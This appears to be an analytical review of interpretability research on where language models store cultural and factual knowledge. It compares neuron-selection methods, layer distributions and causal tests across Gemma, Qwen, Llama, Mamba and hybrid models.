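| None | 0 | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Found with BLEnD | 8,087 | 37.9 | 50.7 |
| Found with NormAd | 7,989 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Found with both | 1,347 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Found only with BLEnD | 6,740 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| Found only with NormAd | 6,642 | 62.2 | 50.5 |

Disabling the neurons found with both sets of questions lowered BLEnD scores about three and a half times as much per neuron as disabling those found with BLEnD alone. Disabling the neurons found only with NormAd hardly affected BLEnD scores. The researchers conclude that knowledge and values can share neurons, which fits the drop in NormAd scores from disabling the BLEnD-only neurons. The table equally suggests that "culture-general" neurons vary, and that some are useful for one kind of cultural question but not another.

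### The layers where they cluster

In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, nearly half of the culture-general neurons are in just seven MLP modules:

| Layer | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-general neurons in the MLP module | 429 | 409 | 491 | 469 | 685 | 785 | 612 |

If the selected MLP neurons were spread evenly, each module would have about 154. Layer 13 has five times as many, or about 5% of the neurons in its MLP module. The MLP modules in layers 41 and 43 have none, and neither do many attention modules, including those in layers 0 and 2. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the concentration as "shallow to middle", and their maps of the other five models look similar. The seven largest groups in Gemma-3-12B are all in the first third of its 48 layers. That is slightly before layer 17, where the MLP effect for facts peaked in GPT-2 XL, which also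 has 48 layers.

An experiment on the same model suggests that attention just above these layers carries false claims about a culture from the prompt into the answer. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three models a situation, a country and a false statement about the country's customs, and asked for advice. One prompt stated that Indonesians open gifts as soon as they receive them, though they usually wait. Only 14.2% of Gemma-3-12B's answers matched the real custom. When the researchers stopped every later position from attending to the false statement, the share rose to 66.5%, close to the 68.0% for prompts without the statement. Blocking this attention only in layers 18 to 23 produced 86% of the improvement.

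The false statement affected the answer mainly through attention in a few layers a little below the middle of the model, without erasing the knowledge stored in the model. The order resembles the one for facts, with MLP modules first and attention later. But the experiment traced a custom stated in the prompt, so it can't show that knowledge from the MLP neurons in layers 7 to 14 takes the same route.

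Methods that examine whole residual-stream states locate cultural knowledge in much later layers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) swapped these states between prompts about different cultures in 18 models and checked whether the model then preferred the other culture's answer. The swap worked best at a median depth of 89%. Late states include what earlier layers added, so neurons in the first third of the layers could still supply the knowledge.

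### Neurons for a single culture

To find neurons for one country, CULNIG repeats the search using only that country's questions. It takes the top 0.3% of neurons, applies the country filter and then compares each neuron's score for this country with its scores for all 16:

z = (score for this country − mean score) / standard deviation

It drops neurons with z below 0.5, meaning those whose score for a culture is less than half a standard deviation above their mean score. For example, a neuron whose scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 stays on Iran's list if its score for Iran is 2.6, but not if it is 2.4. This requirement is lenient, since about five of a neuron's 16 scores would pass if they followed a normal distribution. A neuron can therefore count as "culture-specific" for several cultures.

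Yamamoto and colleagues did this for eight countries. In Gemma-3-12B, each list contained between 2,101 and 3,041 of about 3,390 candidate neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, each contained between 345 and 782 of about 1,970. When the researchers masked one country's neurons, accuracy usually fell most on BLEnD questions about that country. They ranked the 16 cultures by loss of accuracy, with 1 for the largest loss, and averaged the ranks over the six models. China and South Korea each had an average rank of 1.00 when their own neurons were masked. Mexico had 1.17, and Iran had the weakest result, at 3.50. The pattern was similar on CulturalBench but not on NormAd, so these neurons seem to have less to do with etiquette.

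In some cases the neurons weren't specific to one culture. Masking the Indonesian neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered BLEnD scores for every culture, and the researchers suspect that these neurons help with the task itself.

Related cultures often suffered too. After Mexico itself, the culture most affected by masking Mexican neurons was Spain, with an average rank of 3.83. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the two share neurons. Indonesia came next, however, at 4.00, and it has no comparable connection with Mexico. Some cultures' questions may simply be easier to disrupt. One way to allow for this is to compare each rank with the average rank of the same questions when the neurons of the other, unrelated countries are masked:

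| Neurons masked | Questions about | Average rank | Same questions, other countries' neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | West Java | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Mexico | Spain | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mexico | Indonesia | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Spain | Mexico | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 6.5 | 11.7 |

By this measure, masking Mexican neurons affects questions about Spain no more distinctively than questions about Indonesia, and masking Chinese neurons hurts performance on questions about Spain slightly more (3.67) than masking Mexican ones. The evidence in the opposite direction is more convincing, because masking Spanish neurons clearly affects questions about Mexico, which are normally hard to disrupt. The clearest case is West Java, which is part of Indonesia.

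The researchers also grouped the cultures by continent. When they masked British neurons, the other European cultures had an average rank of 5.4, compared with 9.5 for cultures elsewhere. When they masked Indonesian neurons, the averages were almost the same, at 8.97 for the rest of Asia and 9.00 for other continents, even though the effect on West Java was strong. Asia is evidently too broad a category to capture cultural similarity.

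Studies using other methods also found overlap between related cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that related cultures share features for cuisine, geography and ethnicity, while features for institutions and government tended to belong to one country. Early layers mostly held verbal markers of identity, and richer cultural meaning appeared later. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied models that process both images and text. In two of them, each with 28 layers, neurons selected for the Spanish-speaking cultures as a group were unusually concentrated in layers 0 to 5, perhaps because they respond to cues from the shared language or region. Some of the overlap between Spain and Mexico could therefore come from shared words rather than shared customs, although CULNIG's search questions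 were in English.

### Switches or pieces of knowledge?

A culture-general neuron could switch the model into a cultural mode, in which case it should help on nearly every cultural question, or it could contribute particular pieces of knowledge. To distinguish these possibilities, Yamamoto and colleagues looked at the scores of several neurons on individual BLEnD questions for which Gemma-3-12B gave the right answer a probability above 0.5.

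The highest-scoring culture-general neuron had a positive score on only 29% of these questions. Since each score is the maximum over all tokens, the method found no token where the neuron helped on the other 71%. The high-scoring questions came from many countries and all three topics. Neurons from the middle and bottom of the list, both in MLP modules, had positive scores on 20% to 30% of questions. The top neuron for Iran scored highly on questions about Iran and neighboring Azerbaijan, but its score was positive on only 38% of the questions about Iran.

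The researchers conclude that these neurons encode concepts rather than a general signal that the question is about culture. The low percentages do make such a general signal unlikely. But the top neuron is a coordinate of an attention query in layer 15, not part of an MLP module, so it fits the description of a stored concept poorly. Such a neuron has no value vector of its own and affects the answer only by changing how strongly a head attends to each position. It may help the model find the relevant words in some questions without supplying any knowledge about them.

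### How far the MLP majority depends on the cutoffs

CULNIG selects 1% of the MLP neurons but only 0.2% of the attention neurons. In Gemma-3-12B, attention accounts for 35% of the neurons counted, but at most 786 of the 8,087 selected neurons, or just under 10%, can be attention neurons. These preset rates therefore guaranteed that most of the culture-general neurons would be MLP neurons.

Yamamoto and colleagues had reasons for the unequal cutoffs. They masked growing shares of the top MLP neurons in Gemma-3-12B, did the same separately for attention neurons, and tracked accuracy on each benchmark. They later checked the chosen values by raising one cutoff at a time:

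| MLP cutoff | Attention cutoff | Neurons masked | BLEnD (%) | CulturalBench (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 15,426 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| 3% | 0.2% | 22,770 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 65.2 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 8,868 | 37.8 | 61.8 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 9,652 | 37.5 | 61.0 | 74.9 | 73.4 |

Tripling the attention cutoff hardly changes any score, but it would raise the share of attention neurons to about 24%, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how much each type of module contributes. Disabling the additional MLP neurons does lower scores, but by at least as much on the general tests as on BLEnD, so these neurons don't seem to be specifically cultural.

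The search for culture-specific neurons gives better evidence, because it used a single cutoff of 0.3%. The map of neurons for China in Gemma-3-12B still shows most of them in early to middle MLP modules. But MLP modules contain 65% of the neurons, so a random sample would also come mostly from them. Activation times gradient may also underestimate the importance of queries and keys, because they act through attention weights that can saturate.

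The unequal cutoffs can't explain the pattern by depth. CULNIG ranks the MLP neurons of all layers together, so the 1% could have come from any layer.

### Whether the method overlooks late neurons

Other steps in the search could favor early layers, which matters because a study using a different method finds culture neurons mainly in the upper layers. The country filter is the easiest to rule out. The cutoffs for Gemma-3-12B admit about 8,160 candidates, so the filter removed only about 70, too few to move the peak.

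The filter had more effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where it removed about 710 of 4,980 candidates. When the researchers left out the filter and masked those neurons as well, accuracy on the CountryRC test problems fell from 96% to zero in Llama and from 100% to 0.13% in Phi-4. A model that had only lost the ability to process country names would still guess right about a quarter of the time. The filter therefore seems to have protected neurons that the models need to give a valid answer, as well as neurons that respond to names.

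Subtracting the scores on question-free prompts changes the selection much more. Without this step, the country filter removed about 1,670 candidates in Gemma-3-12B instead of 70. Masking the remaining 6,494 neurons did about the same damage on BLEnD, but lowered CommonsenseQA to 70.1% and QNLI to 67.5%. The subtraction excludes many neurons that help with multiple-choice questions in general. Some of these are probably in late layers, where the model turns its choice into a letter. Yamamoto and colleagues report test scores for this variant but not which layers its neurons are in, so it isn't clear how much the subtraction shifts the distribution across layers.

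The format of the questions may matter even more. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found late MLP neurons that directly raise the score of an answer such as a city. On a multiple-choice question whose answer is "B", a late neuron that raises the score of "cookie" doesn't help the model answer, so CULNIG is unlikely to find it. Running the search on BLEnD's open questions could show whether late layers hold neurons that directly raise the scores of cultural answers, but the CULNIG study used those questions only to test the neurons it had already found.

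Taking the maximum over tokens may also favor early layers. A neuron in an early layer can affect the answer at any token, while one in the last layer can do so only at the final position, so the early neuron has many more chances to get a high score by luck. If scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum over 60 tokens would be about 2.3, compared with zero for a single token. The question-free prompts correct for only part of this, because they are shorter.

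Yamamoto and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring neurons in Gemma-3-12B. One took the mean over tokens instead of the maximum. The other replaced the activation with the neuron's input weights and multiplied those by their gradients. Both selected neurons mainly in the first and last few MLP layers, so the layer distribution depends heavily on the scoring method. But masking the neurons chosen by the mean lowered the BLEnD score only to 59.5%, and masking those chosen by weights lowered it to 56.5%, compared with 37.9% for the original method. The early-to-middle neurons that the original method found are therefore not just noise, though it may have missed others in later layers.

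## Why do some studies find culture neurons in late layers?

CULNIG found Gemma-3-12B's culture neurons mainly in early to middle layers. But *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) searched four models, including a version of Gemma-3-12B, and found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers.

CULNIG selects neurons that help a model answer questions about a culture, while Namazifard and Galke selected neurons that fire mainly on one culture's texts. The texts also differ in language between cultures, and most of the evidence suggests that the late-layer neurons have more to do with a language and its typical wording than with knowledge of a culture.

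### Selecting neurons by entropy

Namazifard and Galke built MUREL, a corpus of 85.2 million tokens, from 69 existing datasets. It covers six cultures, each mainly through its own language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The material includes proverbs, idioms, poetry, social norms, dialects, slang and polite speech. It also includes answers to value surveys, which the researchers rewrote as statements such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

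The search has three steps:

1. Record how often each MLP neuron fires on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and keep the 1% with the lowest entropy. These are the language neurons.
2. Do the same with 10 million MUREL tokens per culture to get the culture neurons.
3. Remove the neurons that are also on the list for the culture's language. The rest are "pure" culture neurons, on average 56.7% of the culture neurons.

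Language and culture neurons were both concentrated in the upper layers, and the pure ones were distributed similarly but more sparsely. Llama-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English text, had a second peak in the lowest layers.

To test what the neurons do, Namazifard and Galke set them to zero and measured perplexity on 100,000 held-out tokens per culture. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

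perplexity = exp( average of −ln p(next token) )

A perplexity of 10 means a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Masking a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts, while masking the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the pure neurons alone produced about 76.3% of the increase. The selected neurons therefore affect the model's predictions, but this test doesn't show whether they supply facts about a culture or words in its language.

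No neuron was in the pure sets of all six cultures, which the researchers took to mean that cultural representations are highly specific. But a search for low-entropy neurons excludes those that fire equally often on all six cultures, so it could not have found most of the culture-general neurons that CULNIG was designed to find.

### The attempt to reproduce the result

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma-3-12B with the published code and found the following numbers of neurons. The last row shows the share of culture neurons that remained after the third step.

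| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
| Share that is pure | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Overall, 51% of the culture neurons were pure, close to the original average. But two-thirds of the pure neurons came from Chinese, and Danish and German had almost none left.

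The pure Chinese neurons, the only ones that Yamamoto and colleagues mapped by layer, were also concentrated in deeper layers. The language and culture neurons raised perplexity most on texts in the matching language, but the pure neurons had little effect on any text, so the attempt to separate culture from language failed. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the culture neurons are really language neurons.

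They then masked each set and tested the model on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. None of the sets changed the scores much. The two sets for China are fairly comparable because they are similar in size, with 2,667 neurons in CULNIG's list and 2,462 in the pure set. Masking CULNIG's list lowered BLEnD scores most on questions about China, whereas masking the pure set made little difference.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the late neurons to answer cultural questions in English. It is weaker evidence about other languages, because all the test questions were in English, the language in which masking had raised perplexity least. A neuron that helps the model write Chinese would hardly affect the scores. BLEnD also has no questions about Denmark, Germany or Russia.

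The reproduction wasn't exact either. Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version. Settings such as the length of the text passages may also have differed. These differences could explain why the pure neurons lost their effect, but it is less clear why the neurons would still be in late layers.

### Why firing rates favor language

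A firing rate is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a text about a culture are not specific to that culture. Suppose one neuron responds to a common Chinese grammatical particle and fires on 5% of tokens in Chinese texts, while another responds to mooncakes and fires on one token in 5,000. If neither fires on other texts, both have an entropy of zero. But Namazifard and Galke require language neurons to reach a minimum firing rate in at least one language, and a similar rule for culture neurons would keep the particle neuron and discard the mooncake neuron. CULNIG takes each neuron's highest score over the tokens of a question, so a high score on one token can be enough to select a neuron.

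Removing the language neurons only partly solves this problem. If a neuron is just inside the 1% cutoff on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia, it counts as pure culture even if it responds to the same Chinese words in both. A neuron that responds to informal Danish could also count as pure culture, since it would fire often on everyday conversation but rarely on encyclopedia articles.

The texts for each culture also differ in genre. MUREL's sources include classical Chinese poetry and German fairy tales, so a neuron that responds to verse may be mistaken for a Chinese culture neuron. A corpus of the same texts translated into all six languages would avoid this, but it would leave out much of what is distinctive about each culture.

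### What perplexity can miss

The two groups also tested their neurons with different measures. Suppose one token in a 100-token passage names a holiday dish. If masking one set of neurons adds 0.1 to −ln p for every token, perplexity is multiplied by e^0.1, a 10.5% increase, though the model may still predict the dish's name correctly. If masking another set affects only the dish's name, cutting its probability from 0.5 to 0.005, −ln p rises by 4.6 for that token, or 0.046 on average across the passage, and perplexity rises by only 4.7%.

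The first set looks more important by perplexity, but only the second removes the knowledge needed to answer a question about the dish. So both studies could get the results they did, even in the same model.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the entropy-selected neurons on questions, but they didn't report how masking CULNIG's neurons affects perplexity on MUREL. A small effect would support this explanation. It would be even better to measure perplexity only on words that carry cultural information, so that small changes across ordinary words don't dominate the result.

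### Holding the language constant

Selecting neurons by how often they fire doesn't always pick out neurons in late layers. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* used firing rates too, but with English questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups. It recorded firing only on questions the model answered correctly and selected 1% of the MLP neurons for each culture.

The study compared four rules for selecting neurons. The table shows the share of tokens from cultures A, B, C and D on which each of three invented neurons fires, and how each rule scores those neurons for culture A.

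| Neuron | Firing rates for A, B, C, D | Firing rate for A | Entropy | Distance from the mean | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.145 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.150 | 0.20 |

The first rule selects neuron 1, which hardly distinguishes the cultures. Entropy selects neuron 2, which doesn't distinguish A from B. Distance from the mean ranks neuron 3 slightly above neuron 2. ConAct, a new rule that measures the lead over second place, ranks neuron 3 first by a clear margin.

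The researchers then masked each culture's neurons and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change on questions about the same culture, followed by the average change on questions about other cultures.

| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
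| Distance from the mean | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
| Lead over second place | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

In Qwen and Pangea, the last two rules found neurons that matter mainly for their own culture, although both rules use only firing rates. The entropy rule found no such neurons in any model. In LLaVA, disabling the neurons it selected did the most damage, but the damage was equal across cultures. This version of the rule finishes by ranking the low-entropy neurons by firing rate, so the sets for different cultures may largely overlap. Its failure therefore doesn't reliably show that the method Namazifard and Galke used would also fail.

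In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the selected neurons clustered in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, though ConAct also spread its choices fairly evenly over the middle and late layers. Pangea, which builds on a closely related Qwen model, had a similar profile. LLaVA's profile depended much more on the rule:

- Firing rate and entropy selected many neurons in the earliest and latest layers and across a broad range from layer 1 to layer 20, but few in layers 21 to 27.
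- Distance from the mean selected mostly layers 15 to 24.
- ConAct selected relatively many neurons in layers 0 to 6.

Nevertheless, the last two rules did almost the same damage in LLaVA, about one point more than random masking. A causal effect this small doesn't identify a single depth. The paper's introduction places the overall pattern in the middle to late layers, but its results section places it in the early to middle layers.

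The Qwen result is the most useful for comparison, because the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in which Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons in late layers. With English questions, the neurons were mostly in early layers. This suggests that the late peak comes at least partly from comparing texts in different languages. The images and the different selection rules could also have contributed to the difference.

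The original Qwen result may also come from a search of only about a fifth of the model's MLP neurons. Namazifard and Galke count 100,352 neurons in the model, or 3,584 per layer, but percentages in the vision-language study imply about 530,000.

### Three stages of multilingual processing

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the late neurons respond to patterns of tokens typical of a culture's texts. They draw on an account from earlier research in which a model processes a prompt in three stages:

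1. Early layers turn the words of any language into a shared representation.
2. Middle layers work out the answer in that representation.
3. Late layers turn the result into words of the required language.

If someone asks in Danish for the capital of Denmark, the middle layers would arrive at roughly the same answer as for an English question, and the late layers would produce "København" instead of "Copenhagen". A neuron that favors Danish spellings would fire often on Danish text and raise perplexity when masked, but an English answer wouldn't depend on it. This explanation matches most of the reproduction's results. It also fits the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found in the lowest layers, where the first stage would have to process the input language.

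The middle stage seems to include choosing which culture's answer to give. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, studied this in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They gave the model a question with lettered options, preceded by a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They then inserted the vector from the last position of that prompt into a second prompt, which asked the same question without that sentence and numbered the options. If the model chose the Turkish option by its number, the vector had carried the cultural context, and if it replied with a letter, the vector had carried a finished answer.

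Vectors from early layers had little effect, and those from late layers produced letters. Only vectors from about layer 23 to layer 30, or 55% to 71% of the way through the model, made the number of the local option more likely. The effect was similar but weaker when the language of the prompt was the only clue to the culture.

Veselovsky and colleagues also averaged the difference between the model's vectors with and without the sentence about the country, and added this average to the model's state. This worked best from about layer 19 to layer 28. Adding vectors computed from translated prompts raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80% on questions about cities, but only from 75% to 77% on CulturalBench. The added vector therefore does much more to make the model prefer a local option than to supply cultural facts, which could still come from earlier layers.

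The three-stage account also predicts that differences between cultures' texts should shrink in the middle of the model. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for recipes. On at least three of four measures, cultural differences faded in the middle layers and only partly returned at the end. The paper interprets this as a loss of information, but two vectors can move closer together and still be easy to tell apart.

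The sparse-autoencoder features in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* fit this account less well, because their cultural meaning grew richer after the early layers. This suggests that the late features do more than choose words, though they may reflect knowledge that earlier modules added.

### Does cultural knowledge get lost near the output?

A different study puts the weak point in the last layers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* tested 18 open-weight models on mythology, using 27 roles such as "the supreme sky god" in ten cultures. It compared three tasks:

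| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe identifies the culture from the model's state at a figure's name | 79% |
| The model chooses the right figure from ten options | 67% |
| The model writes the name itself | 26% |

Chance was about 10% for the first two tasks. When the researchers projected intermediate states onto the vocabulary, the first token of the right name became a frequent top prediction in every model only in the last 12% of layers. They conclude that models represent the cultures but suppress many of the right names when generating the answer.

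The gap is real, but the tasks require different knowledge. The probe receives a sentence that contains the name, such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god", and only has to classify the name as Greek, while the model has to produce the name from the culture and the role. A simple classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 60%. The model could recognize a name as Finnish without having learned which god it belongs to.

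The multiple-choice test is fairer because it also requires a link between culture and figure. But people and models can often recognize an answer they can't recall, so the drop from 67% to 26% doesn't show that the last layers discard a name that earlier layers had found.

The wrong answers don't clearly support the idea that a dominant culture suppresses others either. On multiple-choice questions about Roman figures, 49% of the errors were the Greek counterpart, about four times the rate expected by chance. But when a model failed on all five wordings of an open question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. They would match more often if the model were replacing unfamiliar gods with Zeus.

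The study's comparison of languages is more relevant to the late neurons. The researchers asked each question in five English wordings and five in a language of the culture. Success on one wording correlated with success on another at 0.57 on average when both were in the same language, and at 0.29 when they were in different languages. English worked better for Greek figures by 24 percentage points, while the local language worked better for Finnish figures by 6 points and Chinese figures by 7. The last two gaps are small, given that two sets of English wordings for Mesopotamian figures differed by 4 points. Still, the language of a question affects which names a model can produce, and late neurons that serve one language could be part of the reason.

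### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing studies change the method, the language and the test all at once. A better experiment would use one version of Gemma-3-12B and vary the culture and the language of the questions separately. For example, researchers could mask the late, entropy-selected neurons for Chinese and ask open questions about China and Iran in both English and Chinese. The three explanations predict different results:

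| Questions | Neurons hold knowledge of China | Neurons serve Chinese in general | Neurons supply Chinese words for Chinese customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About China, in English | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| About China, in Chinese | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| About Iran, in English | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| About Iran, in Chinese | Little change | Accuracy falls | Little change |

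BLEnD already has open questions about each culture in English and in the local language, so only the questions about Iran would need a Chinese translation. The researchers should run the same test on CULNIG's neurons for China and compare each set with random neurons from the same layers.

If accuracy fell only on questions about China asked in Chinese, the neurons might supply the words for the answers, or they might hold knowledge that the model can use only in Chinese. Asking the same questions with lettered options would help to distinguish these cases, because a model that had lost only the words could still choose the right letter.

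## Does the pattern hold in other model families?

The best-known evidence for an early MLP site at the end of the subject's name comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models of similar design. Researchers have since usually found the same site in newer transformers, models without attention, models that fill in blanks and models that take speech as input, although early attention plays a larger part in some models than in GPT-2 XL. The evidence is thinnest for mixture-of-experts models, a design now common among the largest models.

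### Early attention in Qwen models

Choe and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 17 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Five were GPT models, three LLaMA, five Qwen and four DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models are distillations, which here means Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The sample therefore contains three families, and eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen.

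For each model, the researchers sampled 100 facts that it completed correctly, then ran three tests at the last subject token.

The first method was restoration, as in the original causal tracing. Restoring early MLP modules had the strongest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and their distillations, restoring early attention modules also had a strong effect, most of it in the fourth layer.

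In the second test, knockout, the researchers set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and collected the model's top 50 tokens. They counted how many resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, using a similarity cutoff of 0.7. For example, "fight" matches "combat" (0.71), but "cinema" doesn't match "movie" (0.68). Removing early MLP modules sharply reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and the smallest LLaMA model. In the Qwen models, removing early attention modules also sharply reduced it.

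Severing gave a different answer. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when the researchers severed each kind of module:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test the Qwen model depends on attention even less than GPT-2 XL does. The severed layers were those where each module's effect was most concentrated according to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all layers have the same effect and close to 1 if a single layer has all of it. The coefficient doesn't depend on the size of the effect. In a 28-layer model where only one attention module has any effect, it is 27/28, or 0.96, whether that effect is 0.01 or 0.5. The high concentration of attention effects in Qwen therefore doesn't show that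 attention contributes more than the MLP modules.

Choe and colleagues attribute the small effect of severing attention to other attention modules, which may deliver the same information. An MLP module works on each token alone, so it has no such alternative route. The researchers therefore trust the knockouts more, and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

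The design of the severing test could also produce the same result. Only the state at the last subject token is clean in that test, and the earlier tokens of the name are still noisy. An attention module that carries information from "Quill" to "Bridge" would therefore carry a noisy version whether or not the researcher severs it. The test can hardly detect attention's role in assembling a name, so its small percentages don't show that Qwen models can do without early attention.

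All three results are compatible with a simpler account, in which early attention prepares the vector and MLP modules recall the fact from it. Suppose attention in layer 4 puts "Quill Bridge" into a form that later modules can use, and the MLP modules in layers 10 and 14 supply "Oslo". Removing the attention output deprives the MLP modules of the input they need, so the answer is lost. Restoring that output can bring the answer back if its signal is strong enough to overcome the noise. Severing the MLP modules destroys most of the effect. Yet the attention weights in this example contain no facts about Oslo. The experiments do establish that early attention matters more for recall in Qwen models than in most GPT models.

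One of the paper's controls complicates this account. The researchers repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, whose names need no assembling, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen models. But attention at a token can also read from that token, so an early head may transform the subject's own vector into a form that later modules use. Restoring that head's clean output would then bring back the subject's identity.

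The cause of the difference is unknown. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none of these separated the two groups. LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, much closer to Qwen's 151,936 than to GPT-2 XL's 50,257, yet it behaves like GPT-2 XL.

A model's family doesn't reliably predict its pattern either. GPT-2 Large showed a strong early attention effect in the restoration test. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no such effect in that test, but its knockout result depended mainly on early attention. Most distilled models resembled the model they came from, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results.

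Other groups have found the same early attention effect, but it played a smaller role. When Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B, the early-to-middle MLP modules were still the main site, and early attention made a secondary contribution. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching on several language models and found that early MLP and attention modules at the subject's tokens were important in all of them. Early attention in Qwen therefore seems to add to MLP recall rather than replace it.

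### Mamba and hybrid models

Every model in that comparison has separate attention and MLP modules. Mamba, a design from 2023, has neither. It keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token:

new summary = A · old summary + B · input

output = C · summary

The matrices A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and let the rest fade. In each layer, Mamba multiplies the result of this process, s, by a gate g computed from the token's own vector. An output matrix W then adds the product to the residual stream:

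o = W · (s ⊙ g)

The state-space path s is the only part that moves information between tokens, so it is the natural counterpart of attention. The gate or the output matrix may play the role of the MLP module.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, then the largest model in its family. They corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé. As in GPT-2 XL, restoring states had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and at the last position in later layers. The change was abrupt, with restored states mattering almost only at the subject up to layer 46 of 64 and almost only at the last position after that.

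Mamba has the same early and late sites as a transformer, but they correspond less clearly to different modules. The state-space path had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. No component matched a transformer's MLP modules, which have a strong effect only at the early site. When Sharma and colleagues severed each path in turn, the output matrix mattered most at both sites.

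*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attention-cutting experiments on several Mamba models, using 672 facts that all the main models, including GPT-2, predicted correctly. Blocking information about the subject from reaching the last position in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every model.

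GPT-2 depended on the relation in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on it mainly in later ones. Sharma and colleagues had found an effect of the relation in Mamba's early to middle layers, but they blocked its information from reaching any later token, whereas Endy and colleagues blocked only the link to the last position. Part of the relation's information may therefore reach the last position through the tokens in between. Endy and colleagues also found, but could not explain, that stopping the last token from using its own input in Mamba-1's final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1.

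Newer models often combine attention with a running summary of the text. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers keep a running summary and the fourth uses attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what each part carries from one piece of text to the next. They had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 process a context, kept only the attention memory or only the running summary, and then asked a question.

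With only the attention memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the context, but with only the summary they found none. When following instructions about the language of the answer, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the summary and about 1% with only the attention memory. When Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention memory of one context with the summary of another, the models gave the first context's value in the second context's language at least 99% of the time.

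*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the summary layers (a form of linear attention) also help determine what the attention layers look up. Both studies of hybrids are about retrieving information from the prompt, so they provide little evidence about which layers supply facts learned in training.

### Masked diffusion models

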